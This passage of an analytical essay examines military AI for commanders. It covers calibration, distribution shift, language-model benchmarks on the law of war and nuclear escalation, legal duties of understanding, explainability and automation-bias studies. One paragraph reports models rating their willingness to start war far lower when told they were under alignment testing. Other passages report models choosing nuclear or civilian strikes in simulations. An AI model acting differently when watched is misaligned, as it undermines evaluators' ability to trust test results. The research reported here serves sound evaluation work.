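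More recent descriptions are vaguer. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, credits Maven with "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but that phrase can't be compared with a ceiling of 1 in 500. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. The armed forces may well hold better figures in classified reports, and a commander with the right clearance should ask to see them.

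### Confidence scores

Recognition software often shows a score beside each label, such as "launcher, 0.90". The score measures only how closely the object resembles the training examples. Labels scored 0.90 are not guaranteed to be right 90% of the time, although it is natural to read the score that way.

Testers can check whether a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. They collect several hundred outputs with scores near 0.90, establish what each object really was, and count how many labels were correct. If about 90% were, the score is calibrated at that level. If only 60% were, the model is overconfident, and engineers can often correct the scale.

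Even a calibrated score can mislead when the base rate changes. Suppose testers calibrated the software on equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, so that a score of 0.90 meant nine launchers for every harmless vehicle. If harmless vehicles outnumber launchers by 99 to 1 in the search area, there will be 99 harmless vehicles for every nine launchers with that score. The software and the images are as good as before and the screen still shows 0.90, but the chance that the label is right has fallen from 90% to 9 in 108, or about 8%.

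Armed forces have done little to teach people how to use confidence scores. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026) writes that doctrine for handling these scores and uncertainty is limited. She used to direct analysis at the geospatial agency and argues for much faster adoption of computer vision, so she has no obvious motive to exaggerate the gap. She considers it sensible risk management for analysts to return to manual review until the doctrine improves.

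Better wording would help commanders question a system's predictions. Probasco and colleagues compare two messages that a system might display. The first gives a 90% chance of an uprising. The second reports that social unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90% of the cases where analysts had observed the same indicators. The second gives a commander reason to ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled this one. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be as low as 61%. Small samples are normal here because there are at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from, while weather forecasters have vast numbers of observations.

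### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

A system that tested well may perform poorly after what engineers call a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was built for and those in which it is used. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston. The model might not work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks quite different. In 2020, models that had successfully predicted shopping and traffic began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. Retailers soon noticed, but a targeting staff may not notice similar failures, since nobody can easily visit a bombed building to see what it was.

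War constantly causes such shifts, and targeting is especially sensitive to them. General analysis often requires knowing only that an object is a tank, but Pierson points out that targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90, a similar-looking Russian model. That takes finely labelled images, which go out of date as the enemy modifies equipment and tries new camouflage. Secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the recent images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent changes to a model after it passes the test.

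Deception is worse than an ordinary change of conditions, such as snowfall, because the enemy can choose a change that the software handles badly. An opponent who discovers that a certain net hides launchers will put it on every launcher, and a weakness that affected 2% of the test images may then affect nearly all of the real ones. An average error rate is little help here, so commanders should also ask what happened when a team tried to fool the system, how long the team needed, and which conditions nobody tested. The risk assessment should give the error rate for untested conditions as "unknown", because an average taken from other conditions would only be a guess.

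### Language models in military decisions

An error rate is harder to establish for a language model that proposes plans, because experts may disagree about the right plan. Researchers have instead tested parts of the task, such as knowledge of the law, performance with bad information, and consistency.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military rules about the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. The models, mostly older or smaller ones, had average scores of 81% to 95%. However, the questions revealed a lot about their answers. One described an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asked for the main constraint "according to doctrine on civilian harm", which showed that a constraint existed and roughly where to look for it.

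A planner has to notice a legal constraint without being prompted. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asking for a course of action. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop in the field, complied at 31%. When the researchers compressed that model to make it run faster, its compliance fell to 7.5%, so testing the full version would not have shown how often the version a unit might carry breaks the law. Most violations happened because the model failed to recognise that a rule applied. Models in Meta's Llama 4 family scored 94% on the multiple-choice questions and 76% in *WARBENCH*, although the two teams may have used different versions.

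Li and colleagues then degraded the information given to the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the quality of the best model's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when they deleted 40% of the scenario, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the conflict, which an enemy could exploit through deception. Quality was also lower in cities, where most of the civilians are, than in open desert (0.80 against 0.94 for the same model).

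Three language models assigned these scores using checklists written by military lawyers, and all three were also among the models being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, the three graders' legal verdicts matched those of human experts 85% to 93% of the time. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but a fall from 0.84 to 0.48 is probably too large to be explained by the grading.

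A model can also give different answers to the same question. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to choose among courses of action in 151 scenarios, varying the wording and the country being advised. They ran each prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, the same model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this instability. Asking five times takes little effort and exposes it, but agreement does not prove that an answer is right. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, in about 2% of its answers. The benchmark does not define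 correct answers, and it has no human comparison group to show whether generals would agree more often.

A system may also behave differently in use than in a test, for reasons unrelated to the facts of the case. In the simulated nuclear crises of Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2's median level of escalation was 175 when the game was open-ended and 900 when it had a deadline, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. The length of a crisis seems to matter too. Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) reports 90 simulated crises run with three models that are now old. Depending on the model, between 17% and 67% of the runs included at least one strike on a civilian target, and the expected civilian deaths per strike on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Half of the available actions were military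 strikes, which may have made the models more likely to choose them, so the rise over time is more informative than the totals.

The most awkward result for testers comes from *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026), which asked 20 models, many of them recent, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, and collected 12,800 ratings. In half of the trials, an added sentence told the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. With that sentence, the average rating fell from about 21 to 7, and ratings fell for every model. The experiment was highly stylised and does not show that any model set out to deceive. But commanders have reason to ask whether the testers' prompts looked like a test, and whether they reproduced the deadlines, long exchanges and muddled reports of a working headquarters.

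These experiments all tested models working alone, but a commander relies on a staff that uses one. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI in those two fields, found no paper that tested whether decisions made with AI-assisted intelligence were faster, more accurate or better calibrated. A headquarters could run a small version of that test during an exercise. It would give comparable teams the same cases with known answers, let only some teams use the software, and count the wrong targets each team approves.

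## How much a commander needs to understand

Few commanders will run such tests, and many will never read a full test report. None could trace how a neural network turned a satellite image into the label "launcher". They still have to accept the risk of acting on that label, so they need some understanding of the system. Armed forces have not settled how much. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), Branka Marijan writes that promises that commanders will understand their AI systems are coming under strain in Ukraine and Gaza. She attributes this partly to a lack of clear guidelines on how much commanders need to understand, and partly to off-the-shelf software and the nature of the technology.

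### Good faith and the Rendulic rule

At a minimum, the law requires commanders to decide in good faith, a duty that the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* imposes but does not define. McCullough, writing for the Lieber Institute, argues that a commander who deliberately stays ignorant of a system's limits does not meet this duty, and that briefings from people who know the system would be evidence of good faith. He expects commanders to have at least a basic understanding of the processes involved, but thinks it would be unreasonable to expect them to absorb, on a battlefield, the fine points of adjusting a mathematical model.

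That understanding also has to stay current. McCullough compares the duty to the old "one bite rule" of the common law, under which a dog's owner became liable once he had reason to know that the animal was dangerous. A commander who has seen the software mislabel vehicles has had the same kind of warning. (McCullough adds that this does not entitle anyone to one free war crime.)

Commanders also have some protection against hindsight. In the autumn of 1944 Lothar Rendulic, a German general retreating across Finnmark in northern Norway, had his troops devastate the region because he wrongly believed that Soviet forces were close behind. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of other crimes but acquitted him of this one, because he could honestly have concluded from the situation as it appeared to him that the destruction was necessary. Under what lawyers now call the Rendulic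 rule, a court judges a commander on the information available when he decided. The judges cited little legal authority for the rule, but many states have since accepted it.

The Rendulic rule would be a poor defence for a commander who never asked. The tribunal noted that extreme cold and short days had made air reconnaissance almost impossible, so Rendulic could hardly have found out more. Suppose instead that testers have reported that a targeting aid often mistakes water tankers for missile launchers in snow. Their report is on the headquarters' own network, and a phone call would have been enough to learn of the problem, but the commander approves a strike in January without having asked about the system's limits. McCullough suggests that the rule's protection may come with a duty to spot-check a system's data. That seems right, because otherwise the safest course for a commander would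 be to learn as little as possible.

The Red Cross's commentary on the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions supports this reading. Attackers who have even a slight doubt must call for more information and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Voss gives examples in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*. An attacker with a blurred image can request electronic intelligence from the same coordinates to check whether anything there is emitting like a military radar. An attacker who has detected a radar signal can request imagery, which may reveal a large apartment complex nearby. Voss finds that scholars have written a great deal about how certain an attacker must be, but much less about the analysis that produces that certainty.

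The rule protects a commander who asked and was given a wrong answer in good faith, for instance because the testers had missed a fault. The commander's position is less clear if they asked for the error rate and nobody knew it. The strike may still be lawful if other evidence supports it. But the commander knew that the error rate was unknown, and a court could count that as information available at the time.

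William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, puts more of the burden on the state. He argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that states should not acquire unlawful weapons, so commanders may assume that a system issued to them is lawful. Commanders must still stay within the limits set by the system's legal review and its concept-of-use document, which describes how the force intends to use it. On this view, a commander can lawfully use software whose outputs nobody can fully explain.

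This is a sensible division of labour, since a battalion commander cannot repeat a weapons review. However, the review establishes only that she may use the system, not that a particular building is a lawful target. The arrangement also assumes that she has read the system's limits. If the document excludes use in snow and she does not know that, she cannot keep to the limit.

### What governments and the Red Cross ask for

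In 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agreed to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations. The training should help them make judgements that suit the context and reduce automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a machine's advice. The declaration is not legally binding and does not define how much understanding is sufficient. Most usefully, it covers those who approve a system's use, so a general who never operates the system needs training too.

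Britain's 2022 principles for military AI require that systems and their outputs be "appropriately understood" by the relevant people. The Ministry of Defence accepts that how much a person needs to understand depends on their role and the system. It also accepts some machine-learning systems that are hard to explain fully, provided that it can audit either the systems or their outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for them.

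Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle go further in a 2024 discussion note from the UK government. They write that the human overseer "needs to understand how the machine has reached its decision", but acknowledge that the scientists who create such algorithms find them hard to interpret. Taken literally, their requirement would rule out most neural networks, so the 2022 wording is more realistic.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is more concerned with what users can do with their understanding. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* calls for users who can understand and challenge a system's outputs, taking account of the system's limits in the circumstances of use. To do so, they need time to deliberate, another source to check against, and the practical freedom to disregard the output. The ICRC considers it unlikely that anyone would satisfy the law by relying solely on one system's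 output to decide whether an object is a lawful target.

Arthur Holland Michel, whose study the ICRC was commenting on, doubts that users can always meet this standard. A complex tool may combine several analyses that different people used to carry out, leaving its user only to approve or reject a finished plan. That user may be willing to question the output but have no way to do so.

The ICRC's wording is at least easy to test. In an exercise, trainers can give an officer a faulty recommendation, with the information and time she would have in a real operation, and see whether she finds a reason to reject it.

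### The dispute over explanations

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two forms of opacity. A system is opaque in practice if an expert could in theory follow each step, but the model has too many connections to examine or developers replace it before anyone has finished examining it. It is opaque in principle if nobody could follow it, for instance because people can't tell what the patterns the model has formed from the data stand for. Large neural networks are usually opaque in both ways. Opacity also depends on the person, since an engineer may learn something from an output that means nothing to a colonel.

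Explainable AI methods give some account of what drove an output. A common one is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that counted most towards the label.

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that armed forces need to know how their AI systems work internally. They complain that companies either do not make their systems transparent or keep their methods secret to protect a commercial advantage. They suggest contracts that would let trusted government partners audit software that stays closed to everyone else. They caution, however, that even for software that only detects objects, explainability depends heavily on the model, its training data and the setting, and often gets worse when the data change, as they do in war.

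Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, accepts that explanations help engineers build and repair systems but doubts that they help operators much in combat. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, a program examined a photograph of a dog and produced two very similar heat maps, one as evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other as evidence that it was a transverse flute. A short explanation may leave out the factor that caused a mistake, while a full one may take too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that explanations will become a formality. Commanders might assume that anyone trained on one explainable system can safely run another, and cut the time operators spend learning the new one.

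Some evidence suggests that explanations help people whose job is to check a system. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which the wolves stood in snow, so it detected snow instead. They showed its results to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, and 10 trusted it. After the students saw which parts of each picture the classifier had relied on, only three still did. These students had relevant training and plenty of time, so they were more like testers than like a tired commander who must decide quickly.

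The experiment also bears on Boothby's question of whether good test results can replace an explanation. He worries that a system could get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same logic in war with disastrous results. The snow detector would have passed any test that used similar photographs. Testers therefore have good reason to demand explanations even if commanders never look at them.

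*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), which the Pentagon helped to fund, found that researchers rarely test with people whether AI systems are explainable. A force that buys an "explainable" system should ask the supplier whether its explanations have helped soldiers catch errors, though the supplier may well have no data.

A commander who insisted on understanding the reasons for every recommendation would also lose some good advice. Andrew Hill and Dustin Blair, in a 2025 article for War on the Rocks, recall a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Human masters at first dismissed it as a mistake, but it proved pivotal. Hill and Blair argue that as AI systems become more capable, commanders will find it harder to understand why the systems' advice is good. They may be right, but Go has fixed rules and a final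 score, and engineers could have AlphaGo play itself millions of times and count the wins. Nobody can test an invasion plan that way, so a commander has much less reason to assume that a plan is good when its reasoning is unclear.

### Familiarity and trained judgement

Commanders who get little from explanations need another way to tell when a system is likely to fail. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people get to know a system the way a handler gets to know a dog. He argues that we trust other people even though we cannot see into their minds, and that an owner often trusts a pet more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing less about why it behaves as it does. Tank commanders similarly sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what.

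Dog handlers, however, find out within seconds whether the dog has obeyed. A targeting staff rarely gets such feedback, and without it, familiarity can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners do not always predict their animals' behaviour well, and that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. Familiarity also takes time to build, and under the 2026 US strategy a new model could replace a familiar one within a month of the new model's public release.

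Wood and Rebera combine the two requirements. They argue that a person with trained judgement can responsibly use a system that nobody fully understands if they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes would be. Anyone without that knowledge should not use the system, and someone who barely has it should set tight limits, such as a small area, a short period or cautious settings. By default, they would leave an opaque system switched off if a person or a simpler, predictable program could do the work.

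*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026) gives a good example of a fact that belongs in this minimum. Scale Donovan, an AI planning tool, cannot do geographical calculations. If a planner asked it to allow for terrain or rates of movement, its answer would be a guess. A commander needs to know that a person must calculate how long a column will take to cross the hills, but she does not need to know why language models have this limitation.

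Wood and Rebera's advice on when to switch on an opaque system is less convincing. They treat judgement as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload. Their example is a commander who can handle the present threat but expects that a second front would overwhelm her, so she considers handing some of the intelligence analysis to software. That is reasonable, but they add that anyone who delegates like this should end the day with almost no judgement left, because otherwise the delegation was unnecessary. A commander who followed that advice would have little in reserve for a surprise attack at dusk. Tired people are also bad at noticing how tired they are. The rule about minimum knowledge does not depend on this advice and is worth keeping.

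### Reliability and fit

Knowing a system's typical mistakes is most useful when staff can check its outputs. They can look at the footage to see whether a vehicle was a tank, but they can't look up whether a plan will work. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026), who directs research at the US Army War College, argues that reliability figures are therefore too narrow a basis for trust. A plan can fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a coincidence in the data. Pfaff borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which have no right answer. The location of a missile battery is a puzzle, while what the enemy's general will do next week is a mystery.

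Citing work by John Zerilli and colleagues, Pfaff also shares the Army's worry that a long run of success makes people careless.

He proposes that commanders instead judge "fit", meaning how well the people, software and procedures together suit their environment. *Fighting with Data* opens with an example of what this involves. Software flags a group of armoured vehicles in a valley because they are too widely spread for a defence and too irregularly spread for an attack. The soldiers on duty suggest that the formation may be a feint or protecting something valuable, such as air defences. They look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would favour one explanation, and the software refines its analysis as reports arrive.

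The commander could not use an accuracy figure to decide how far to rely on the resulting theory, but she can still judge three kinds of fit that Pfaff describes. Representational fit is whether the display showed the relevant facts clearly. Inferential fit is whether the soldiers and software together produced plausible explanations that took account of the situation. Adaptive fit is whether they acted in time and revised their view when, for example, the expected supply vehicles did not appear.

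This describes what a commander wants from a planning staff better than an error rate does, but it is also easier to get wrong. Pfaff remarks that predators need to catch only enough prey to survive, but a mistaken strike, unlike a failed hunt, may kill a bystander. He also endorses a measure called "cognitive resonance". Its inventors, Attila Putnoki and Tamás Orosz, define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's changing preferences and expectations, so a program that always agreed with the commander would get a perfect score.

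Pfaff himself accepts reliability figures for software that classifies objects. Commanders should therefore keep counting the objects that targeting software mislabels, and use fit to judge forecasts and plans that have no such count.

### Dividing the knowledge within a command

Pfaff concludes that commanders and staffs do not need AI systems to be fully explainable. They already trust tools they do not fully understand, because someone has calibrated them, procedures limit their use, and colleagues check and challenge the results. He cites the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied a ship's crew and found that the knowledge needed to navigate was spread among the sailors, their charts and their instruments, and that no one sailor held all of it.

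When knowledge is spread across several people, each may assume that someone else knows what they don't. A lawyer may assume that the testers tried the system in snow, while the testers assumed that nobody would use it in winter. Each person therefore needs to be responsible for a definite part of the knowledge.

McCullough wants military lawyers to instruct targeting staff on how they can and cannot use a system's output, much as a military judge explains "reasonable doubt" to the members of a court martial. The lawyers must therefore understand the system's limits themselves. Boothby says testers must reproduce the data and tasks that the system will encounter in use, and test for every known cause of malfunction, including hacking, corrupted software and sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They must also check whether the system reliably warns its operator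 when something has gone wrong. Wood and Rebera add that senior commanders may make decisions with a general understanding of a system, while unit leaders should know which of their people understand it best. If a subordinate lacks the judgement to use the system, a superior should take the decision away from them.

These positions can be combined into a working standard. It is a synthesis, and no armed force has adopted it in this form.

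| Role | What they must know | What they can leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The system's purpose, how often and in what ways it fails in conditions like the present ones, and what nobody has tested | The mathematics and inner workings of the model |
| Legal adviser | The limits in the legal review and concept of use, the error rate, and what the law requires beyond the system's output | Engineering details that do not affect those limits |
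| Staff | Where the data come from, what the scores mean, how to check an output against the raw material, and how the system behaves from day to day | How the developers built the model |
| Testers | Performance in each condition, the causes of failure, the effect of every update, and whether the system gets right answers for the right reasons | Whether a particular attack is worthwhile |

Testers also have to report in words a commander can use. "It misses half the launchers once snow has fallen" will help a brigade commander more than "recall degrades under distribution shift."

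Before accepting the risk of using a system in an operation, the commander should be able to answer eight questions:

1. What did the developers build this system to do, and are we using it for that?
2. Can we check its output, as with a label on a vehicle, or is it a forecast that we can only judge?
3. How often is it wrong in conditions like ours, and who measured that?
4. Which of the conditions we expect has nobody tested?
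5. What does a typical mistake look like, and would my staff recognise one?
6. What has changed since the last test, in the software, the surroundings or the enemy's behaviour?
7. What evidence from outside the system will we require before we act on it?
8. Who could die if it is wrong, and am I the person entitled to accept that risk?

Sometimes nobody will know the answer. The commander may still be able to use the system, but only for more limited purposes, such as deciding where to send a drone for a closer look, not what to strike. However, a commander who cannot describe a typical mistake the system makes lacks the minimum understanding that Wood and Rebera require and should not act on its recommendations. The staff should write down the answers and date them. If a strike goes wrong, investigators will want to know what information the commander had at the time, and a record made beforehand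 is much better evidence than memory.

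## How well officers weigh machine advice

A commander who knows a system's typical mistakes may still follow it when it makes one. This is automation bias, which can lead a person to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

Researchers have run a few experiments on military personnel, and most found less deference to machine advice than legal and ethical writers feared. These writers often assume that officers will defer to targeting software. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, complains that they repeat this so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without evidence.

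### The aircraft test

The best-documented of these experiments grew out of a study of civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each person played ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds, after giving an answer, they received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

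People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice. The estimated chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their grasp of a subject. The differences are modest, and the sample included few real experts, since only 25 people answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the advice was often right. Still, the pattern is a reason to be wary of very short courses, which might teach soldiers just enough to make them overconfident.

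In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer.

| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
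| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate, wrong-advice rounds only) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when AI advice was right (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still in testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The first two rows describe the same mistakes. The raw rates are lower because Kahn and colleagues divided the mistakes by all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. The adjusted estimates cover only the rounds with wrong advice, which roughly doubles both figures. They also allow for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes towards AI, but that seems to matter much less. Before allowing for these, the cadets' rate was already 7.8%, or 20 mistakes in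 what must have been about 258 rounds with wrong advice.

The adjusted figure is more useful to a commander. When the machine was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12. The estimate is rough because there were so few mistakes (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), but its interval does not overlap with the public's (15.0% to 21.3%).

The experiment is good evidence about over-reliance but weak evidence about algorithm aversion, the label Kahn and colleagues give the third row. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But the cadets' figure in that row comes from 229 rounds, and only about 258 rounds can have contained right advice. The cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, so in most of those 229 rounds they had probably given the right answer, received the same answer from the algorithm,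 and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer.

The last two rows cover human and AI advisers together. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser was extensively tested, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, or trust that matches a system's real reliability. That interpretation is generous, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Responding to a claim about testing is a good habit in an army whose claims are true, but an exaggerated claim would presumably have swayed the cadets just as much.

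### From cadets to commanders

The cadets were about 22 years old and had never commanded a unit in war. Horowitz, who worked on both studies, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026). Fewer than half of those invited took part. Participants earned a small course bonus for finishing and faced no penalty for wrong answers.

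They were also much better at the task. Members of the public got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested, and it seems harsh to call that bias. But the adjusted estimate accounts for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained.

The timing of the two surveys is harder to adjust for. The public took the test in 2022, and by the time the cadets took it, chatbots had made AI mistakes familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. But they accept that some of the cadets' greater exposure to AI must be due to the later date. The groups also differ in nationality, because the public sample came from nine countries.

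Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have identified the cause of the gap between the groups. West Point teaches AI to every cadet, and the cadets scored nearly twice as high on AI knowledge. But once the researchers had accounted for which group a person belonged to, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Selection, military discipline or practice at recognising equipment could explain the gap as well as AI teaching could.

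The experiment also left out two situations that matter a great deal in a headquarters. In the harder rounds, an essential feature of the aircraft was hidden, so participants could not check the advice by looking. The researchers reasonably excluded these rounds from their count of mistakes, but a commander reading a recommendation based on fused intelligence is often in the same position. They also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to correct an answer without a prompt. An older experiment, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, compared people doing identical tasks with and without an automated aid. The aid caused people to miss events it failed to flag, although it modestly improved their performance on everything else. A staff with a ranked list of targets could similarly stop looking for launchers that are not on the list.

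### Experiments with other military users

Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, worked with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross to test the assumption he complains about. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), they built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers provided more detailed information. In the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), they call the first result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

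Whether that aversion was a mistake depends on how reliable the software was compared with the officers. An officer who wants more evidence before approving a machine's proposal to bomb a crowded street may be taking the precautions the law requires. The experiments measured officers' willingness to approve strikes, not whether they chose the right ones. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

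The result is also hard to reconcile with the reported 20-second checks of Lavender's suspects. Both could be accurate, because the experiments tested how people weigh information for themselves, and those officers reportedly no longer had to. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures can cause over-reliance even if no individual operator is biased.

Australian trainee officers seem to have ignored the machine's advice altogether. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 of them short films and asked them to act as gunners protecting a patrol (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). A stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless, and the trainee chose whether to shoot. Some films had labels like those recognition software adds, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels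 made a statistically significant difference. In one set of films, trainees made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, and accurate labels did not measurably help.

With only 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers had also warned the trainees that the labels might be wrong, and suspect that some disregarded them as a result. The trainees could also see the stranger for themselves, and people tend to trust what they see, whereas a colonel approving a strike from a list cannot see the target.

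Evidence about more senior officers is limited to what they say. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of whom had decades of service. Each officer rated their trust in a fictional AI technology nine times, while Lushenko varied features such as its precision, its autonomy and the casualties it caused. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The number of civilian deaths mattered most, and trust fell to 0.47 at the highest toll. International regulation raised trust, but adoption of the technology by China or Russia made no difference.

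One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Lushenko concludes that senior officers do not defer to machines uncritically. In an earlier study, *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024), he and Robert Sparrow found similar caution about handing decisions to machines. But people who express caution in a questionnaire may act differently when they are tired and have many recommendations to review. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce stresses such as lack of sleep. He also told the officers how many civilians had died, which no commander knows when deciding whether to trust a recommendation.

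### Patriot and Vincennes

Two air-defence disasters show how people have handled machine advice. Both of the systems involved could identify aircraft and propose targets for a person to approve, though neither used machine learning.

In 2003, US Army Patriot batteries in Iraq misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, attribute the mistakes largely to how the Army had taught crews to use the system. Official guidance made automatic engagement the default because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time to decide. Training emphasised drills over judgement, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it without question. In some of the friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval, but the crews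 had learned to give that approval and confirmed attacks on wrongly identified targets.

The Navy took the opposite approach with Aegis, a similar system on its ships. Several sailors helped identify each contact, and a training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe could malfunction. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Writers on automation, including Kahn and colleagues, cite this as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output.

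However, Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* reports that the Aegis computer had switched the airliner to a different track number and given its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet elsewhere over the Gulf. When the captain asked about 4474, his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but they were describing the jet. At least part of the error therefore came from confusing design rather than distrust of the machine.

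The same account describes an officer who trusted Aegis too much. Commander Carlson of the USS Sides, a nearby ship with a less capable radar, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner. He kept this to himself because he assumed Aegis was giving the Vincennes a better picture than his own.

Investigators concluded that the Vincennes' crew had misinterpreted the computer's data on altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays, as the newspaper's *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. Both remedies suit the case better than a general instruction to trust the computer more, since that kind of trust caused the deaths in the Patriot shootdowns.

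### What training and displays can change

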